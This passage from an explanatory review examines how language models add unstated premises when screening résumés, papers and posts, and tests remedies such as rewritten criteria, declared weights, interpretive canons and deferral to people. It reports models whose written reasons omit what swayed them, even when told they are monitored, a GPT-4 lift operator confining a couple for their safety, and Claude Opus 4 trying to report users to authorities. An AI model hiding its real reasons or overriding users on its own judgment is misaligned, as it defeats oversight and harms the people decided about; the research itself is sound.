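*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that noise affects explanations as well as decisions, so a single run is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. The effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found are too consistent in direction to be noise, but some of the individual changes could be. Suppose that after a sentence is added, 200 rejections become approvals and 100 approvals become rejections. Perhaps the sentence caused only 100 of these 300 changes, and the other 200 would have happened anyway. If the model mentions the sentence in 36 of the 300 cases, it has disclosed it in 12% of all the changes, but possibly in 36% of those the sentence caused.

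Noise can't account for most of the problem, though. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the same questions repeatedly and calculated how predictable their decisions could be at best. The explanations fell far short of that limit for both models.

People also misreport their reasons. Rastogi cites an experiment in which participants chose between faces and then received the one they had rejected. At most 26% noticed, and the rest justified a choice they had not made. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment likewise never mentioned the defendant's character in their reasons. Replacing a human screener with a model may therefore reduce candour less than it seems to, although nobody can rerun a recruiter on 2,500 altered files to find out what influenced the decisions.

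### Asking a model to list its assumptions

An operator could ask the model which premises it added. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) has a model list its assumptions along with the code it writes. A developer can compare that list with what the code does, but a shortlisting decision offers nothing similar to inspect, so a plausible list could still leave out the assumption that mattered.

The closest test of whether asking improves disclosure is by Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's own views. They then measured

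undisclosed adoption = (share of answers that follow the user's view) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision to follow it)

If half the answers follow the user's view and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, the rate of undisclosed adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. For every model, this rate was higher when the view came from a document retrieved by a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference matters for delegated decisions because case files often reach a model through tools.

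Prompting models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed that gap for only 7 of the 15. For Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because undisclosed adoption rose for users' messages. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either. The attribution prompt covered sources but not assumptions, so asking models to disclose their assumptions might help more.

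Asking a model afterwards has a different weakness, because the question itself may prompt the answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models confirmed having seen a hint 99.4% of the time when asked, possibly for this reason. An employer could likewise prompt a yes by asking "did you count part-time work pro rata?"

Models can still report, with some accuracy, how much weight they give to different factors. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on example choices, such as between flats, that followed randomly generated weights, without showing it the weights. The weights it later reported correlated at 0.54 with those it used, and at 0.74 after further training in reporting them. Squaring these figures shows that the reports captured about 29% and 55% of the variation in the weights. The reports were well above guesswork but too rough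 to tell an employer how much a missing year of experience counted against an applicant.

### What written reasons can be used for

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence that explanations are informative. They gave 18 models 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly descriptions of people, with questions such as whether an employee would soon leave or a patient had heart disease. Other models then tried to predict the decision on the second case, with and without the explanation for the first. The researchers measured

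gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If prediction accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had reached the same decision, so they were more than generic justifications. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The gain is an average, so it is little help in judging whether the explanation one applicant receives can be trusted.

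A reviewer can check a written reason without trusting that it explains what caused the decision. If the stated reason is that employment dates are missing, the reviewer can look for them in the file. That check would have caught the 32% of complaints that Rastogi found to be plainly wrong. If the stated reason is that the posting requires full-time work, the reviewer can read the posting. The reviewer can also check whether the reason contradicts the decision, as sometimes happened in the résumé audit, and whether the model treated other applicants with the same shortcoming the same way.

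These checks show whether the stated ground is accurate and whether the criteria support it. An applicant can also use the stated ground to appeal. But when Claude rejected a loan applicant over a debt-to-income ratio, the ratio it gave matched the file. Finding the effect of religion required running the application again with a different sentence about religion.

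## Ways of limiting discretion and how well they work

Models' written explanations include only some of the premises they add, so an organisation may do better to leave models fewer gaps to fill. It can rewrite its criteria, state how to weigh them against each other, or give the model only part of the job. Researchers have tried these methods and several others, mostly on tasks where they could compare the results with people's decisions.

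### Rewriting the criteria

A systematic review surveys all the studies on a question. To select papers, researchers write inclusion and exclusion criteria, apply them to titles and abstracts, and read in full only the papers that pass. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) tested 15 models on 24 such reviews, whose authors had recorded which papers they kept.

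Nine of the models screened all 34,528 papers and usually reached the same overall decision. Their average agreement was 0.86 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa but more reliable when one answer is much more common than the other. Agreement on individual criteria varied far more. It was 0.97 on whether "the paper is a primary study", but 0.26 on a criterion about papers that mention a topic in passing and "do not fully or partly focus on it". That phrase is vague, but "important part of the study" is also vague, and agreement on the criterion containing it was 0.88, so whether a vague term leads to disagreement evidently depends on the papers too.

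The researchers then revised the criteria of seven reviews on which the models had done badly. They spelled out acronyms, split criteria that combined several conditions, rephrased negatives, and took definitions of vague terms from the reviews themselves. They also deleted criteria about publication year or venue, which an abstract rarely shows and a database filter could apply instead. Average agreement among eight newer models rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, but some criteria changed a great deal:

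| Revision | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Negative inclusion criterion became an exclusion criterion, with its acronym spelled out | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Another inclusion criterion from the same review became an exclusion criterion | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Language requirement split off from a longer criterion | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Remainder of that longer criterion, about prototyping methods | 0.48 | 0.42 |

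The gain in the first row seems to have come from correcting a drafting mistake. The review was about software practices for developing minimum viable products (MVPs), basic first versions of a product. One inclusion criterion was that papers "do not mainly comprise software development-related MVPs". A literal reading of this admits papers on hardware and excludes the software papers the review was about.

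Splitting a criterion isolates the part that needs interpretation but doesn't specify how to interpret it. Splitting the longer criterion helped less than Huotala and colleagues suggest. They cite that criterion as clear evidence for splitting and write that the part about methods has "no more ambiguity". All eight models agreed about which papers were in English, but they agreed no better than before about the methods.

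The revisions also did little for accuracy. In a sample from the seven reviews, the average model missed 95 of about 107 relevant papers before the revisions and 89 after. Nearly half of the total improvement came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. A measure that also penalises wrongly included papers did not improve. These reviews were unusually hard, since the researchers chose them for their poor results, and some of the original authors' decisions may have been wrong. The authors may also never have written down some of what they wanted their review to cover.

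Rewriting a criterion can help only if the model responds to the new wording. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers and left the answers unchanged. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions aspirin neither recommends it nor advises against it. The judge is also a small, old model, but an employer could cheaply run the same test on its own screener by reversing one requirement and checking whether the applicants' ranking changes as it should.

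### Declaring the trade-off

Resolving a conflict between criteria requires a trade-off rule, however clearly the criteria are defined. To see what would be lost by using such a rule, Pan and colleagues applied declared rules to people's own ratings, without a language model. In the HUMAINE data, each comparison has a verdict on each of four criteria (task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety) and an overall winner.

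The strict Pareto rule leaves 22% of these comparisons undecided. To settle more of them, the researchers required each criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight. Suppose A is ahead on three criteria and B on one. B's criterion can carry at most 40% of the weight, which leaves at least 60% for A's three, so A wins by at least 20 percentage points. If A is ahead on two criteria, B is ahead on one, and they tie on the fourth, the comparison remains undecided, because A's two criteria might carry 20% each and B's one 40%, which would make the totals equal.

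This partial rule decided 756 more comparisons, or 2.5% of the total. Excluding comparisons that the rater called a tie overall, the rule contradicted the rater's preference in 3.9% of the newly decided cases, against 0.9% of those the strict rule had already decided. The declared premise was therefore a good guess about these raters, but less reliable than the strict rule's test of a lead on some criteria and no deficit on the rest. Its advantage is that anyone can read it and object to it.

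Someone who cared more about safety could declare a different rule. In one variant, trust and safety could count for up to 55% of the weight and each of the others for up to 40%, with a minimum of 10%. An answer that was ahead on everything except safety then no longer won automatically, because safety might count for 55% and the rest combined for only 45%. This change made 238 comparisons undecided again and avoided 14 contradictions with raters.

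People who can't name their weights might reveal them through their choices. Pan and colleagues tried this on 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four earlier conflicts from each to narrow down the weights that fitted their decisions. The inferred weights decided 110 more comparisons. Raters had a clear overall preference in 106 of these, and the weights contradicted it in 16 (15.1%). For two raters, no fixed weights fitted even these few choices, and with up to eight earlier conflicts, this was true of four raters. These raters' priorities may have changed with the question, or they may have been inconsistent.

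A declared rule also needs scores, and in these trials the scores mattered more than the rule. As the first section described, contradictions rose sharply when the average of three other raters' scores replaced a MultiPref rater's own. Using a single other rater's scores produced a similar increase, of 29.4 percentage points on a slightly smaller set, so averaging did not cause the rise. The peers' averages did not predict any of the 80 raters better than the rater's own scores did. An employer who declares weights but lets a model score "communication skills" therefore leaves part of the decision to the model.

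### Judging each criterion separately

An operator can have the model record a finding on each criterion and let ordinary code combine the findings. The code always applies the declared rule, so the model can't waive a requirement or add its own weights at that stage. If the findings conflict in a way the rule doesn't cover, the code can defer.

Huotala and colleagues tested this on 1,726 of their papers. Originally, each of the eight newer models judged the criteria and also made the overall decision. In the new version, code derived the decision from a formula such as "meets all three inclusion criteria and neither exclusion criterion". On average, the models found 38% of the relevant papers instead of 41%, and precision also fell slightly. The researchers had also rewritten the prompt, so the code may not account for the whole difference.

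One would still expect such a formula to cause a fall, because a single mistaken finding excludes a paper. If a relevant paper has to pass eight criteria and the model judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the paper passes only 0.95⁸ = 66% of the time. A model that gives an overall decision can keep a paper that seems to fail one criterion but otherwise looks relevant. Huotala and colleagues advise against the change, since missing a relevant paper in a review is worse than reading an irrelevant one. An employer who never authorised waivers might prefer the stricter result, although some applicants would be rejected because of the model's mistakes.

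The model can also judge each criterion in a separate request. This is meant to prevent a halo effect, in which a general impression of a piece of work influences every score. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive LLM judges score criteria both together and separately in September 2026, on 5,003 human-labeled judgments. Separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

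Having the LLM judges take one criterion at a time cost more money, but there is little sign that it made them more accurate. The researchers compared them with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When the LLM judges took one criterion at a time, they were significantly more accurate than Jev in 4 of 27 comparisons and less accurate in 4. When they read the whole rubric at once, they were more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 4. Jev's verdicts were the same in both cases, so the LLM judges' accuracy can't have changed much overall.

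Neither method made up for what the written criteria left out. On six of seven sets of graded work, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower marks on average than the human raters, whether the LLM judges applied the criteria separately or together. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the criteria, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top mark. They proposed this after inspecting the errors and have not tested it.

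### Fixing the method of interpretation

Lawyers have long used rules of interpretation as a partial remedy for gaps that nobody foresaw. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) propose such rules for AI models. They illustrate the problem with GPT-4 playing a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. When told of an epidemic and a lockdown, GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift for their own safety. Although the law's wording had not changed, it later released them, reasoning that more confinement would do more harm than good.

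Legislatures and agencies amend rules that cause disputes and leave records of what they meant. Courts follow precedent and use the canons of statutory interpretation that Hart discussed. A paper by He and colleagues points out that constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to critique its own answers against written principles, had few equivalents of these constraints. In a public exercise to write such principles, some participants proposed that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, while others proposed that nobody should train AI on the principles of DEI. He and colleagues call these proposals irreconcilable without a way to settle the dispute, but whether they conflict depends on what DEI means.

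Their framework adapts two of the legal mechanisms. One revises a rule repeatedly to reduce disagreement among interpreters, and the other puts an interpretive strategy in the prompt. They tested both on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with a panel of models as interpreters. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

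where p is the share of interpreters answering yes. If ten interpreters split five to five, H is 1. If they split nine to one, it is 0.47, and if they all agree, it is 0. Both mechanisms lowered entropy significantly.

Lower entropy means that the interpreters agree more, but the reading they agree on may not be the one the rule's author wanted. A canon is still an added premise, but the author can choose it in advance, and it covers questions nobody has thought of. If our employer wrote "resolve doubts about wording in the applicant's favour", the applicant with two full-time and two half-time years would pass, and so would the one with three half-time years. An employer who dislikes that result can change the canon. A similar canon might also have settled some Bluesky disputes over whether an exception for crude language applied. The model still has to judge whether there is a doubt to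 resolve, which is Hart's objection to canons.

### Training on contradictory policies

The remedies described so far change the instructions. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model, Gemma 2 9B, to apply a moderation policy as written rather than its own standard for what is offensive. They trained it on the same posts under policies that contradict each other. One hate speech policy might ban slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. The same post then needs a different label under each policy, and a model that ignores the policy text cannot get both right.

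This works only if each policy clearly determines the label, because otherwise the model could rely on general impressions. The team drafted a policy, had Claude 3 Opus reword it without changing its meaning, and used an automated system built on GPT-4 to label the same posts under both versions. People reviewed only the posts whose labels differed and then clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. They also made stricter and looser versions of each starting policy and, for some subjects, versions that differed in a single definition.

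The table gives F1 scores on posts and policies that the researchers had kept out of training, except for Ethos, a public data set:

| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

CoPE, with 9 billion parameters, matched or beat the much larger GPT-4o, although GPT-4o is now old. Most of the test policies came from the same drafting process as the training policies, which favours CoPE. The two lead authors work for Zentropi, the company behind CoPE. Training and testing were in English only.

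CoPE addresses a model's tendency to override clear instructions with its own defaults, which Park measured in business dilemmas. It does much less about cases the policy leaves open. Chakrabarti and colleagues removed ambiguous policies from the training data as far as possible, and the model can output only 0 or 1. When a policy has a gap, the model can't defer or state a premise, so whatever discretion it uses stays hidden. The team hopes to add explanations later.

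The rewording step could be more widely useful than the model. An employer could have a model paraphrase its job posting, screen the same applicants under both versions and review those whose result changed. Like DELTA, this finds disputes before they affect anyone. But it would miss a reading that the screener applies under both wordings, such as counting calendar time.

### Bounding the effect of known biases

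Another approach accepts that a judge will respond to irrelevant features and tries to limit their effect on its scores. In bias-bounded evaluation, Feuer and colleagues adjust the scores until a chosen kind of irrelevant change rarely moves them by more than a set amount.

Let f(D) be the judge's scores for a batch of work D, and let D′ be the batch after a random change that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting one answer. The judge's sensitivity is the root-mean-square size of the resulting shift:

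Δ = √(average of ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖²)

If M(D) is the adjusted set of scores, the guarantee is that

Pr(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

The chance that such a change shifts the adjusted scores by more than a tolerance τ is at most δ. The method estimates Δ from sampled changes and requires τ to exceed Δ√(2/δ). If τ is too small, the method can first pull the scores towards a central value, which reduces Δ. It then adds random noise up to a calculated limit.

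Suppose reformatting typically moves a résumé's score by 0.2 on a ten-point scale, and an employer wants at most a 2% chance of a shift above 0.5. Since √(2/0.02) = 10, the typical shift Δ must be below 0.5/10 = 0.05. Pulling every score four-fifths of the way towards 6 is enough, because it reduces Δ to 0.04. A score of 9 becomes 6.6 and a score of 4 becomes 5.6. The noise may then have a standard deviation of up to about 0.02.

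The protection in this example comes from compressing the scores. The noise adds no protection, since independent noise can't bring two scores closer together on average, and the theorem allows as little noise as the user likes. Compression doesn't change who passes. If the employer's cutoff was 7, the matching cutoff on the new scale is 6.2, and the same applicants pass unless the noise changes their result. A résumé that reformatting pushed from 6.9 to 7.1 on the original scale still crosses the cutoff. The guarantee limits how far a score moves, which matters if people read the scores as precise measurements, but it doesn't limit how often a decision changes.

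The guarantee is also narrow, as Feuer and colleagues stress. It holds for one batch and one way of generating changes, and it covers unknown biases only if their effects are no larger than those of the generated changes. They tested it on four older judges, whose adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The paper's abstract gives the tolerance as 0.5, but its list of settings gives 0.05, so it isn't clear how tight the tested guarantee was.

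By definition, the changes must preserve everything relevant to the criteria, so the guarantee doesn't cover the choice between two permitted readings. For example, a judge that counts calendar time for every applicant could pass with a sensitivity of zero. The experiments also treated low schematic adherence as a bias to correct, although some of that variation may be discretion the prompt authorised.

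### Passing open cases to a person

In an open case, a model can avoid adding a premise by deferring. The cost depends on how many cases are open and how well the model recognises them. If there are N cases and s is the share that are open, the number passed to people is

N × [s × d + (1 − s) × f]

where d is the share of open cases the model defers and f is the share of settled cases it defers needlessly. Suppose a screener defers 70% of open cases and 10% of settled ones, which is within the range of the hospital agents in CliniCARE-Bench. For 1,000 applications, at six minutes per deferred file, the workload would be:

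| Share of cases open | Open cases deferred | Settled cases deferred | Recruiter's time | Open cases the model still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 98 | 11 hours | 6 |
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 22 hours | 60 |
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 40 hours | 150 |

When open cases are rare, the recruiter spends most of the time on files that the criteria already settled. In the first row, halving the needless deferrals would leave the recruiter 49 fewer files to review, whereas recognising every open case would add six. When half the cases are open, the recruiter does much of the screening, and improving the criteria would make more sense. In HUMAINE, the partial weights cut the number of undecided comparisons from 6,693 to 5,937. At two minutes per comparison, that would save about 25 of the 223 hours.

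Deferral moves the discretion to the recruiter, who still has to choose a reading of "three years" but has the authority to do so and can be asked about it. A hundred deferred files may raise only a handful of questions, and a recruiter who answers each one once and adds the answer to the criteria won't have to answer it again. Handling each file separately would be slower, and two recruiters might treat the same work history differently.

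An organisation that can't review every open case could review the riskiest ones. Pan and colleagues tried a rule that weighted the four HUMAINE criteria equally and chose whichever side was ahead. It decided 26,710 comparisons and contradicted the raters in 487. The partial weights did not support 2,222 of its verdicts. A person reviewing only those verdicts, 8.3% of the total, would have seen 54% of the contradictions. Statistical models trained to predict contradictions did about as well with the same number of reviews. These results don't show how many mistakes the reviewer would have corrected.

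Having a second model review decisions is cheaper than having a person do it, but the second model often makes the same mistakes as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's most confident errors on graded work and found that the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. They also simulated passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge. Even with the cutoff for "uncertain" chosen on the test data, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

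### Rules or guided judgment

Most of these remedies replace judgment with rules, which not everyone considers an improvement. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, argues mostly for judgment. It grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to get around by manipulation. But rules don't anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly, while judgment can adapt and weigh considerations the rules leave out. The constitution also suggests that training a model to follow a narrow rule even where it defeats its own purpose could make the model behave worse elsewhere. It keeps firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be very serious.

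By contrast, Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that large platforms largely forbid their front-line moderators to use discretion, because thousands of people have to reach the same decisions. The policies are meant to be black and white, and they grow longer as policy writers add exceptions. A few difficult posts go to specialists who know what the platform wants and have time to think.

He and colleagues don't object to broad standards as such, but they think a standard's value depends on institutions that guard against misreading it, such as appeal courts. They see nothing similar for a model applying a principle on its own. Their example is a principle used in early constitutional AI that favoured answers "less risky for humanity in the long run", which a model could read as permission to act against a user for the greater good. They note that in tests Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to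 report users to the authorities, though they accept that it is hard to trace such behaviour to a particular principle.

Part of this disagreement arises because people have different jobs in mind. A general assistant receives requests that no drafter could foresee, so Hart's reasons for leaving some questions open apply fully to it. But a résumé screener applies the same page of criteria thousands of times, and many of its open questions recur. A rule for half-time work can be written in one sentence, as OPM's is, and an auditor can then check every later decision against it. Without the rule, the auditor would first have to work out which reading the model had used.

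The case for judgment is stronger for a term like "relevant". An employer who replaced it with a list of approved job titles would get consistent decisions but would reject an applicant whose unusual career was the best preparation. Hart's objection to settling questions in the dark applies here, and the paper-selection study gives it some support, since careful redrafting by people who had read the reviews made agreement on a few criteria much worse. The employer can still make judgments about relevance visible by stating what the requirement is for, asking the model to record what experience it counted as relevant and why, and having someone check a sample of applications by changing that experience and running them again.
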